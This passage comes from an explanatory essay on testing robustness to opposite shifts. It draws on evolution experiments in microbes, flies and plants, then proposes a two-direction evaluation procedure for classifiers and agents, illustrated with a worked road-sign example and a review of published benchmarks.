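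Rodríguez-Verdugo, Carrillo-Cisneros and colleagues (2014), in *Different tradeoffs result from alternate genetic adaptations to a common environment*, tested the other direction with 114 lines that had evolved at 42.2°C. The results were similar:

| | Evolved in cold | Evolved in heat |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution temperature | 20°C | 42.2°C |
| Test temperature | 40°C | 20°C |
| Average change in fitness | −9.4% | −9.0% |
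| Lines that became less fit | 63% | 56% |
| Lines with no significant change | 33% | 42% |
| Lines that became fitter | 1 of 24 | 1 of 114 |

Neither direction was clearly safer, although the comparison is inexact because the ancestors and temperatures differed. In the heat-evolved lines, too, fitness at the temperature where they evolved was almost unrelated to fitness at 20°C.

### Why some lines pay a cost and others don't

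A population adapting to one environment can lose fitness in others in two ways. In antagonistic pleiotropy, the mutation that helps in one environment is harmful in another. In mutation accumulation, the population picks up mutations that have no effect where it lives but are harmful elsewhere. Bennett and Lenski suggest telling these apart by restoring the original version of a mutated gene. If this removes both the harm and the benefit, the same mutation caused them, but if it removes only the harm, the mutation was not part of the adaptation.

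Rodríguez-Verdugo and colleagues instead put single mutations into the ancestor. Their lines had mostly adapted to heat by one of two genetic routes, one involving *rpoB*, a gene for part of the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, and the other involving *rho*, a gene for a protein that stops the copying. A common *rpoB* mutation raised the ancestor's fitness at 42.2°C but lowered it at 18°C, which is antagonistic pleiotropy. A common *rho* mutation had no detectable effect at 18°C.

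The evolved lines showed the same difference. Of the 15 lines with the *rpoB* mutation, 10 could not maintain their numbers at 18°C, compared with 1 of the 14 with the *rho* mutation. Whether a line could still tolerate cold therefore depended partly on how it had adapted to heat.

The genetic route by which bacteria adapted to heat may also matter when they return to the cold, but the evidence is weaker. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (2023) reports that heat-adapted lines lost about 11% of their fitness at 42.2°C after further evolution in the cold. The average loss was 15% for lines that had adapted through *rpoB* and 8.5% for those that had adapted through *rho*, but this difference could be due to chance.

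A population can even lose fitness in one environment without gaining any in the other. *Constraints in temperature adaptation reinforce differences in thermal niche* (2025) describes this in *Bacillus mycoides*, a cold-tolerant bacterium. Lines kept at 30°C throughout the experiment became no fitter at that temperature but became less fit at 15°C.

### When evolving in warmth helps in the cold

The single-celled pond organism *Tetrahymena thermophila* gave a very different result. For *Temperature affects the repeatability of evolution in the microbial eukaryote Tetrahymena thermophila* (2021), Tarkington and Zufall kept 12 populations at 24°C and 12 at 37°C for 6,500 generations. Near the end, 21 of the 24 populations grew significantly faster than their ancestors at both temperatures, and none grew significantly slower at either.

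These are the average increases in growth, in doublings per hour, using each population's best 1,000-generation period:

| Evolved at | Tested at 24°C | Tested at 37°C |
|---|---|---|
| 24°C | 0.070 | 0.067 |
| 37°C | 0.065 | 0.078 |

As in other exchanges of training and test conditions, the fair comparison is down each column, between populations tested at the same temperature. Warm-evolved populations came within 0.005 of the cold-evolved ones at 24°C, while cold-evolved populations fell 0.011 short of the warm-evolved ones at 37°C. These gaps are small, but measurements over time support the asymmetry. Between generations 3,000 and 5,000, the temperature at which a population had evolved significantly affected its growth at 37°C but not at 24°C.

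For the first 2,000 generations, the populations seem to have adapted mainly to the laboratory conditions shared by both temperatures. Adaptation to a particular temperature came later, mostly in the cold. By the end, three of the 12 cold-evolved populations had fallen back to about their ancestors' growth rate at 37°C, so true trade-offs might have appeared if the experiment had run longer.

This probably explains much of the contrast with *E. coli*. The *Tetrahymena* strains had come from the wild fairly recently, so they could still gain a lot from general adaptation. Bennett and Lenski's original ancestor came from a line that had already spent 2,000 generations in the laboratory, which left less room for improvements that help at any temperature.

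The reason for the asymmetry is less clear. Tarkington and Zufall suggest that most genes active at 24°C may also be active at 37°C, but not the reverse. Evolution at 37°C would then act on most of the genes that matter at 24°C. This resembles the explanation for climate models, in which warm training data covered most of the important cooler conditions. But the warm populations also divided faster and reached higher densities, which may have contributed to the asymmetry.

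### Salt, acid and other stresses

*Correlated responses to selection across diverse environments during experimental evolution* (Tarkington and Zufall, 2024) describes a second experiment, which exposed 13 populations of a strain that had lived in laboratories for decades to stresses such as salt, ethanol, bleach, acid and alkali. In 35 of 135 comparisons, a population grew faster than its ancestor in the environment where it had evolved but slower in another. Most of the other comparisons showed gains in both.

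However, if a population that evolved in stress X had improved a lot under stress Y, the population that evolved in Y tended to have improved less under X. The rank correlation was −0.39 for a measure combining growth rate and maximum density, but it was weaker and not statistically significant for either alone. Nearly every environment had only one population, so chance differences between populations could affect the pattern.

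Acid and alkali are opposite stresses, unlike most of these pairs. Tarkington and Zufall cite an earlier experiment by Hughes and colleagues in which *E. coli* adapted to acid did worse in alkaline conditions, while bacteria adapted to alkaline conditions did not do worse in acid.

### Flies that tolerated ice

Fruit fly populations kept in the cold are also not always the best at coping with extreme cold. Condon, Acharya and colleagues (2015), in *Indirect selection of thermal tolerance during experimental evolution of Drosophila melanogaster*, used flies from populations that had spent about three years at a constant 16°C, at a constant 25°C, or at a mixture of the two. They reared the test flies at 20.5°C and chilled them in ice for 16 hours. After 75 minutes at room temperature, 92% of flies from the 25°C populations were walking again, compared with 75% from the 16°C populations.

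Flies from the warmer populations had no advantage in extreme heat. At 39.5°C, they typically collapsed after 8.5 minutes, compared with 8.6 minutes for flies from 16°C. Experience of both temperatures didn't protect flies from extremes either. Flies from populations that had alternated between 16°C and 25°C collapsed soonest, after 7.2 minutes. Across family lines, heat tolerance and cold tolerance were unrelated.

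Condon and colleagues compared the groups with one another, not with their ancestor, so the 25°C flies may have gained cold tolerance or the others may have lost it. The 25°C populations had also gone through twice as many generations as the 16°C ones. The result is good evidence against a simple trade-off between adapting to warmth and tolerating cold, but it doesn't show that adapting to warmth made the flies more cold-tolerant.

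### What the meta-analysis adds

Malusare, Zilio and Fronhofer (2022), in *Evolution of thermal performance curves*, combined 47 studies of adaptation to temperature in organisms from bacteria to vertebrates. In the studies that tested at least three temperatures, fitness on average rose at the temperature of selection and slightly above it, but fell at colder temperatures. They conclude that adaptation to heat lowers fitness in the cold. Studies that tested only two temperatures showed no consistent effect, even at the temperature of selection.

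One reason is that growth doesn't change with temperature in a straight line. It usually rises gradually to a peak and then drops quickly. Suppose a population adapts to 40°C either by moving its whole curve up by 5 degrees or by widening the curve. The growth rates below are invented:

| | 15°C | 20°C | 25°C | 30°C | 35°C | 40°C | 45°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
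| Curve moved | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Curve widened | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Tests at 40°C and 45°C can't distinguish the two populations. The population whose curve moved shows a loss of 1 at 15°C and 3 at 25°C. Testing only at the opposite extreme can therefore miss much of the loss, because the ancestor already did badly there. Both patterns occur in real populations. About half of the heat-evolved *E. coli* could still sustain themselves at 18°C, as their ancestor could, but the rest could not.

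The meta-analysis is the best guide to what usually happens, but the studies it averages differ widely. They also use different baselines. Some compared evolved populations with the ancestor, while others compared them with a control population that had spent the same time at the original temperature. Suppose evolution in heat raises growth in the cold by 30%, but a control population improves by 40% there. The heat-evolved population shows no trade-off compared with the ancestor, but it does compared with the control, because it improved by 10 points less. Comparing with a control removes the effect of general adaptation, which the *Tetrahymena* experiment on temperature did not do. Its result is therefore consistent with the average trade-off that Malusare and colleagues found, and suggests that general gains can be large enough to hide a trade-off of this kind.

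### Scarce sugar and plentiful sugar

Adaptation to scarcity can carry over to other kinds of scarcity but not to plenty. Wenger and colleagues tested five yeast strains from separate experiments in which sugar had been scarce for 250 to 460 generations. All five beat their ancestor in those conditions, when sugar was scarce and there was no oxygen, and when they had a limited supply of acetate instead of sugar.

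The yeast's average advantage over a reference strain was largest on acetate, even though the yeast had not evolved on it, and smallest without oxygen. This is probably because the strains had become better at using oxygen to get energy from food, which helps on acetate but not without oxygen. They also took up sugar more effectively, which would help whenever sugar was scarce.

In one sugar-rich test, the evolved strains did no better than their ancestor or only about 1% better. In another, where sugar was plentiful but nitrogen was scarce, all five did worse than their ancestor. Only the second result is a trade-off, because in the first the strains just lost most or all of their advantage. Taking up sugar quickly may be harmful when there is plenty of it, because high concentrations of glucose are toxic to cells and yeast normally controls its uptake tightly.

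### Drought and flood

Trees that tolerate drought tend to tolerate waterlogged soil less well. Niinemets and Valladares (2006), in *Tolerance to shade, drought, and waterlogging of temperate Northern Hemisphere trees and shrubs*, scored 806 species for all three kinds of tolerance. Each kind was negatively correlated with the other two, but the correlations ranged from about −0.14 to −0.73, explaining 2% to 53% of the variation, so many species must be exceptions.

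Later work suggests that the main trade-off is between tolerating drought and tolerating waterlogging. *The triangular space of abiotic stress tolerance in woody species* finds that woody species differ most in which of these two stresses they tolerate, and that shade tolerance varies independently. A review by Puglielli (2023) adds that how well a species tolerates two stresses together depends on which other stresses it faces.

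These results compare different species, so they don't show that making a tree more tolerant of drought would make it less tolerant of waterlogging. Bennett and Lenski point out that comparisons of living species usually don't include the ancestor, so they can't show which abilities a species gained or lost. Species with both tolerances could also be rare because few habitats require both.

The rice gene SUB1A can help plants cope with both too much water and too little. It occurs naturally in some low-yielding rice from India and Sri Lanka, and breeders use it to protect other varieties from floods. CEPCEB's *Increased Drought Survival in Flood-tolerant Rice* (2011) describes laboratory and greenhouse experiments at the University of California in which Takeshi Fukao, Elaine Yeung and Julia Bailey-Serres found that rice with the gene also recovered better from drought.

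Flood and drought seem to call for opposite defences, but they share a damaging step:

1. A flood covers the plant. Many rice plants respond by growing quickly towards the surface, which uses up their energy reserves. SUB1A holds back this growth, so the plant saves energy until the water recedes.
2. When the water recedes, the leaves are suddenly exposed to the air and dry out.
3. In a drought, the leaves dry out because the soil has too little water.
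4. SUB1A helps the plant cope with drying in both cases.

Plants with SUB1A lose less water from their leaves, suffer less damage to the fats in their cells, and increase the activity of genes that help them adjust to drying. This explanation of the link comes from Rural 21's *''Waterproofing'' gene may also protect rice from drought* (2011), with some details from *Diverse Roles of Ethylene in Regulating Agronomic Traits in Rice*.

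A second shared step may be protection from reactive oxygen, a group of molecules that damage cells and can build up under stress. According to *The Oxidative Paradox in Low Oxygen Stress in Plants*, when rice with SUB1A was exposed to a chemical that produces these molecules, it increased the activity of genes for enzymes that remove them. This suggests a link between SUB1A and this protection, but the test used a chemical, not a flood or a drought.

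The rice result is compatible with the pattern in trees, because drought-tolerant species can be less tolerant of waterlogging in general even if a particular gene helps with both. The stresses also differ, since waterlogging mainly affects the roots, while SUB1A protects plants that are completely under water. Better recovery in a greenhouse also doesn't show how much more rice a farmer would harvest after a drought. *Submergence Response and Tolerance of Rice* calls SUB1A the most widely used flood-tolerance gene in rice breeding, which reflects its value in floods.

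### What carries over to learned systems

The analogy between evolving organisms and trained models can suggest what to look for in a model, but a result for bacteria or rice isn't evidence about how a neural network will behave.

Models may make general gains first. A road-sign classifier at the start of training has a lot to learn that would help at both dusk and midday, such as the shapes of the signs. Early training might therefore improve its scores under both shifts, even if later training improves one score and worsens the other. A team could then find no conflict after one pass through the data but a large one after fifty. To check this, the team would need to save copies of the model during training and test each copy under both shifts, as biologists do with frozen ancestors.

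How much improving at one task harms another depends on which mechanisms the two share and how a change affects them. One change can help with both, as protection from drying does for rice and relying less on fine detail does for networks facing noise or blur. But a shared mechanism can also create a conflict, as with the *rpoB* mutation in *E. coli* and the weights that language models use both to yield to pressure and to accept corrections.

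Mutations, however, arise whether or not they are useful, and selection acts on the results. Training usually calculates how each of a network's parameters should change to reduce its error. Chance still affects training through the random starting point and the order of the examples, but there is no reason to expect conflicts in a network to be as common as they were in *E. coli*.

Organisms also inherit genes in groups, so a harmful mutation can spread along with a useful one in the same cell, and it may do no damage until the environment changes. Neural networks, by contrast, lose old skills mainly by forgetting them during later training, which a developer can often prevent by mixing some of the old data into the training set.

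Organisms' energy trade-offs don't carry over to networks either. A plant that puts energy into surviving a flood has less left for growth. A typical network uses the same amount of computation on an image whether it has learned to rely on texture or on shape, so robustness needn't take energy from anything else. A small network may lack the capacity to learn everything it needs for both conditions. A larger one might have enough, but the biological experiments can't show how large it would have to be.

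## How can robustness be tested in both directions?

A second test set is not enough for testing robustness in both directions. The two shifts also need to be comparable, and the results need to show each side separately. Hydrologists have a version of this in the differential split-sample test, with its wet and dry years. A more general procedure has six steps:

1. Name the axis, and say in which sense the two shifts are opposite.
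2. Check that the labels, or the required responses, are right at both ends.
3. Match the sizes of the two shifts by a stated measure.
4. Test several degrees of shift on each side.
5. Fill in a grid of training conditions against test conditions.
6. Report the score in each direction and the worse of the two, as well as the mean.

### Dark and bright road signs

Suppose the carmaker wants to know how training on dark pictures will affect its sign classifier in bright light. Dark and bright are opposite directions on the exposure axis, which photographers measure in stops. One stop brighter doubles the light, and one stop darker halves it. All the figures in this example are invented.

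The team first asks people to read the signs at every exposure. At three stops brighter, people can read only 71% of the signs because the digits have bleached away, so the team drops that exposure. It also drops a few signs that are unreadable at milder exposures and removes the same signs from the dark test, because otherwise the bright test would contain only the easier signs.

The team matches the darker and brighter tests by how far they lower the accuracy of the midday-trained classifier, which is 95% at midday. The mild tests, 2.5 stops darker and 1 stop brighter, each lower it to 85%. The strong tests, 4 stops darker and 1.8 stops brighter, each lower it to 70%. Using the same number of stops on both sides would make the brighter test harder, because one stop darker lowers accuracy by 2 points and one stop brighter lowers it by 10.

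The team then trains four classifiers on equal numbers of pictures. One sees only midday pictures. For the others, the team replaces some of those with dark pictures, bright pictures or both. The accuracies, in percent, are:

| Training pictures | Strong dark | Mild dark | Midday | Mild bright | Strong bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midday only | 70 | 85 | 95 | 85 | 70 |
| Midday and dark | 94 | 95 | 95 | 83 | 56 |
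| Midday and bright | 68 | 83 | 95 | 90 | 83 |
| All three | 78 | 86 | 93 | 84 | 76 |

Averaging each side gives the figures to report:

| Training pictures | Dark | Bright | Mean of the two | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midday only | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Midday and dark | 94.5 | 69.5 | 82 | 69.5 |
| Midday and bright | 75.5 | 86.5 | 81 | 75.5 |
| All three | 82 | 80 | 81 | 80 |

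The classifier with the best mean misreads 44% of signs in the strong bright test, compared with 30% for the one trained only at midday. Adding dark pictures raised accuracy in the dark by 17 points and lowered it in bright light by 8. Adding bright pictures raised accuracy in bright light by 9 points and lowered it in the dark by 2. The midday classifier's results can't show which direction is harder, because the team used that classifier to match the difficulty of the two sides.

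Choosing a classifier by its worse score isn't always right, because one condition may be much more common than the other. If the car meets dark conditions nine times as often as bright ones, the classifier trained on midday and dark pictures misreads 8% of signs across the two, and the one trained on all three kinds of picture misreads 18%. The carmaker might prefer the first classifier and have the car slow down in glare, but it needs both scores to make that decision.

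Small differences in scores may be due to chance. With 1,000 pictures in a cell, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Taking the worse of two scores also slightly understates a classifier's accuracy. If the true accuracy is 80% in two such cells, the lower score will average about 79.3%. The team should also retrain each classifier from several random starting points, since equally accurate copies can differ under a shift.

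A test needs at least two degrees of shift in each direction. Li and colleagues found that, on clean images of digits, classifiers built on CLIP matched networks trained from scratch. At the mildest of ten noise levels, one of the CLIP classifiers was already more than 40 points behind. A test that began at moderate noise would not have shown where the failure started.

### How many models does a correlation need?

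The grid is about prediction under intervention. To learn whether classifiers that do well in the dark also do well in bright light, the team would need many classifiers and a correlation between their two scores. The formula used earlier for refusal rates gives these 95% ranges:

| Measured correlation | 10 models | 20 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.63 to 0.63 | −0.44 to 0.44 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
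| 0.5 | −0.19 to 0.86 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 to 0.98 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

With ten models, even an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a slightly negative true correlation. Navarro and colleagues trained four traffic forecasters, and with that few models, an observed correlation of 0.9 is compatible with true values from −0.45 to 0.998. More test pictures make each score more precise, but they can't make up for having few models. The formula for these ranges assumes that the models are independent, so ten versions of one network provide less evidence than ten unrelated networks.

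In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They disturbed the information given to the agents in two collections of tasks, one of professional work and one of software use. The models' rankings by share of score lost were almost unrelated between the two collections, with a rank correlation of about 0.05, calculated from the published losses. With only ten models, the uncertainty range for that correlation is roughly −0.60 to 0.66, so a fairly strong link in either direction is still possible.

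### Checking what the answer should be

Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, suits both shifts where the right answer should stay the same and shifts where it should change. It compares a system's outputs on two related inputs, so the tester needs to know how the outputs should be related but not what either should be. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a toolkit for testing language models that includes two tests of this kind. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the city name in a complaint about an airline, and checks that the answer stays the same. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer a particular way and checks that it does.

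One pair of directional tests added clearly positive or clearly negative sentences to tweets. A system failed if its sentiment score, a measure of how positive the text is, moved in the wrong direction by more than 0.1. Microsoft's and Google's commercial systems failed about equally often after positive additions, at 12.6% and 12.4%. After negative additions, Microsoft's failed 0.8% of the time and Google's 34.6%. Testing only positive additions would have made the two systems look equally reliable.

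A system that gave every text the same score would pass all these tests, because its score would never move the wrong way. CheckList therefore also includes simple examples with known labels.

Contrast sets test more strictly whether a model changes its answer when it should. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit test examples just enough to change the right answer, for instance by turning a negative film review into a positive one. A model is consistent on a set if it gets the original and every edited version right.

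One model labelled 93.8% of the original reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones correctly, but got both right in only 77.8% of pairs. Its error rates of 6.2% and 15.8% add up to almost exactly the 22.2% of pairs it failed. If all these figures cover the same reviews, it almost never got both wrong, so in nearly every failed pair it gave two opposite reviews the same label. People did about equally well on both versions, at 94.3% and 93.9%, so the edited reviews weren't simply harder.

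For most of the ten datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits would take roughly 17 to 50 hours. Edits for grammatical analysis took 15 minutes each, or 250 hours per 1,000. Gardner and colleagues note that a low score reveals a fault, but a high score doesn't rule out faults in cases nobody wrote. Most of the edits change the right answer, so a team still needs invariance tests, in which the right answer stays the same, just as tests of sycophancy need rates for both yielding and correction.

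Automating the tests takes less work but is less reliable. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) automated 36 of the 191 relations catalogued in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025). Across 561,267 test runs on three language models, the average failure rate was 18%. When they checked 937 reported failures by hand, the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

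False alarms could easily make a comparison of the two directions misleading. Suppose the tests in both directions report an 18% failure rate, but 70% of the failures reported in one direction are false alarms and none are in the other. The real rates are then 5.4% and 18%. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) examines whether an automatic check of meaning makes the edited inputs more valid. Until such checks are reliable, someone should read a sample of the edited inputs from each direction.

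### Choosing shifts that aren't near-duplicates

A benchmark can contain many corruptions and still test only a few abilities. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure whether two corruptions, A and B, are near-duplicates. They train one network on ordinary pictures, one with A added and one with B added. A network's robustness to a corruption is its accuracy on corrupted pictures divided by its accuracy on clean ones, and its gain is the increase in robustness over the ordinary network. The overlap score is

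max(0, ½ × [gain on B from training on A / gain on B from training on B + gain on A from training on B / gain on A from training on A]).

If A and B are the same, both fractions are 1 and so is the score. If training on each does nothing for the other, the score is 0.

For opposite shifts, the score leaves out too much information. For the road signs, with dark as A and bright as B, the side averages give fractions of −8/9 and −2/17. Dividing by clean accuracy makes no difference here because the three classifiers involved all score 95% at midday. The average of the fractions is −0.50, which the formula turns into 0, so a clear trade-off gets the same score as no relationship. Fractions of +0.8 and −0.8 would also give 0, so a team testing opposite shifts should report the two fractions separately.

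The score is better suited to finding gaps and repetition in a set of test corruptions. Among the 15 standard ImageNet corruptions, the types of noise overlapped heavily with one another, so a plain average partly counts the same ability several times. Two new corruptions, a blank border and a blank square over part of the picture, overlapped with none of the 15. Three of four networks known to resist the standard corruptions did worse on both new ones than an ordinary network. The overlap calculations needed thirty trained networks and two weeks on one graphics processor, even with only 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

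In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) built 30 candidate corruptions and kept the ten least like the standard ones. They used a network's internal features to measure how much each candidate's effect on images differed from the effects of the standard corruptions. They also matched difficulty, as in the third step of the procedure. An ordinary ImageNet network had an average error of 58.1% on the standard corruptions and 57.7% on the new ones.

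All seven ImageNet training methods tested had higher error on the new set of corruptions than on the standard one. Patch Gaussian, which adds patches of noise, and AugMix, which blends altered copies of a picture, had nearly equal errors on the standard set, at 49.3% and 49.2%. On the new set, their errors were 56.6% and 52.4%. Patch Gaussian lost almost all its advantage over the ordinary network, while AugMix kept more than half. The new corruptions aren't opposites of the old ones, but a similar comparison could show whether a method has improved robustness in general or only to shifts that resemble its training.

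### Making shifts to order

Image generators can now produce a shift in small steps. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) trained adjustable add-ons for an image generator to gradually introduce changes such as snow or a painting style. Their benchmark has 14 such shifts at five severities. The rankings of more than 40 classifiers sometimes changed with severity. In the painting shift, one network did better than its rivals when the change was slight but worse when it was large. The researchers recommend reporting accuracy at each severity instead of a single average.

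A generated picture may no longer show the right object, so they also built a filter to remove such pictures. On hand-labelled pictures, it removed 88% of the bad ones and 12% of the good ones. An existing filter removed a similar share of the bad pictures but also 36% of the good ones. Many of those were hard cases, so removing them made a classifier look more robust than it was.

Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, control the overlap between training and test data instead. An image generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. They take the training pictures from one region of the possible lists and the test pictures from another, and define the intensity of the shift as

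1 − (size of the overlap) / (size of the test region).

This measure depends on direction. If the training range is 0 to 2 and the test range is 0 to 1, the intensity is 0, but swapping the ranges gives 0.5. It can also assign opposite shifts the same intensity. In one design, the training region is half of a sphere and the test region is the same half rotated. A 45-degree rotation in either direction has an intensity of 0.25. Equal intensity doesn't guarantee equal difficulty, though, and accuracy fell even when the shifted pictures looked much the same to people.

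Splitting existing data differently takes less work than collecting new data. The driving benchmark of Navarro and colleagues could also test calmer scenes if a second split held out the 15% with the lowest risk scores. This would need no new recordings, but each model would have to be trained again.

Xu and colleagues test agents by altering either the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier steps or the descriptions of tools. They remove needed information, add irrelevant information or make something incorrect. Removing and adding information are roughly opposite changes. An agent should ask for missing information, which a simulated user then supplies, but ignore irrelevant information. A separate language model checks that each altered task is still solvable.

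Across five of the models, the most damaging change was adding information in professional tasks and removing it in software tasks.

Other recent benchmarks offer different controls. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) pairs each ordinary tool-using task with light and heavy disturbances, and uses code rather than a language model to generate the expected results. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) alters 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks, for example by rewording a request or making a tool time out. For robots, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) has 22 shifts that are present from the start of a task, plus others that begin partway through.

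### Difficulties and the cost of the remedies

Some kinds of shift have no natural opposite. A clear photograph can gain fog but has none to lose, and a cartoon has no obvious opposite. A team could train on moderately foggy pictures and test on both clearer and foggier ones, but the result would apply to a classifier trained on moderate fog, which may not be the one the team wants to use. The team could also swap the training and test conditions, but that requires a second model and tests a different question.

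Two changes that alter the input by the same amount often aren't equally hard to handle, so the size of an edit can be a poor guide to difficulty. Xu and colleagues found that rewriting a tool's description lowered one agent's success rate by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 and adding a fake one by 4.3. These are net losses of only four, one and one tasks, so the evidence is weak. Still, one plausible explanation for the difference is that a missing tool is easy to notice, while a false description produces no error message.

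Matching by a baseline model's accuracy avoids this problem but makes the test depend on the baseline. Darkness might be much harder for a classifier without normalization, and the team would then choose different exposures. The team could repeat the matching with several baselines and report whether the conclusions change. It could also match by human accuracy, but this takes more labour and may not reflect what is hard for a model.

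Testing five axes one at a time, with three degrees of shift in each direction, takes 30 shifted tests. Covering every combination would take 7⁵, or 16,807, tests because each axis has seven settings including no shift. If each axis also needs three extra training sets, as in the road-sign grid, the team must train 16 classifiers, or 80 with five random starting points each.

Xu and colleagues changed only one thing at a time and still needed 650 runs per model. Only 25 of the 79 tasks in their software collection finished every version within the computing budget. Testing one axis at a time saves a lot of computation, but it misses failures that appear only when shifts are combined, as with the image classifier that was weaker against combined pixel changes and rotations. A team that is only choosing among finished models can skip the retraining.

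Developers can also train on a published pair of tests. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, found that trained agents performed worse under controlled changes to requests, tools' responses and other conditions, and they propose adding disturbances to the training data. This may well produce better agents, but if the disturbances in training resemble those in the test, a higher score is little evidence of robustness to unfamiliar ones.

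A fair test must exclude from training both the test corruptions and anything that resembles them. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on overlaid copies of pictures that they had moved or distorted. These overlaid copies look like blur, and the networks did much better on motion blur without having seen it. Such an improvement requires only a small fraction of the training pictures to resemble the corruption.

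They recommend using one set of corruptions during development and a dissimilar set for the final test. For opposite shifts, the team would need to hold back examples of both. Keeping the final test secret protects it further, but prevents outsiders from finding wrong labels. Releasing the generator and making new examples for each evaluation lets outsiders check the labels, but developers can then train on the generator's output. The carmaker could keep real photographs of dusk and glare from its training teams, though it would need to replace them eventually, because repeatedly choosing classifiers by their scores on the same photographs also favors those that happen to suit those photographs.
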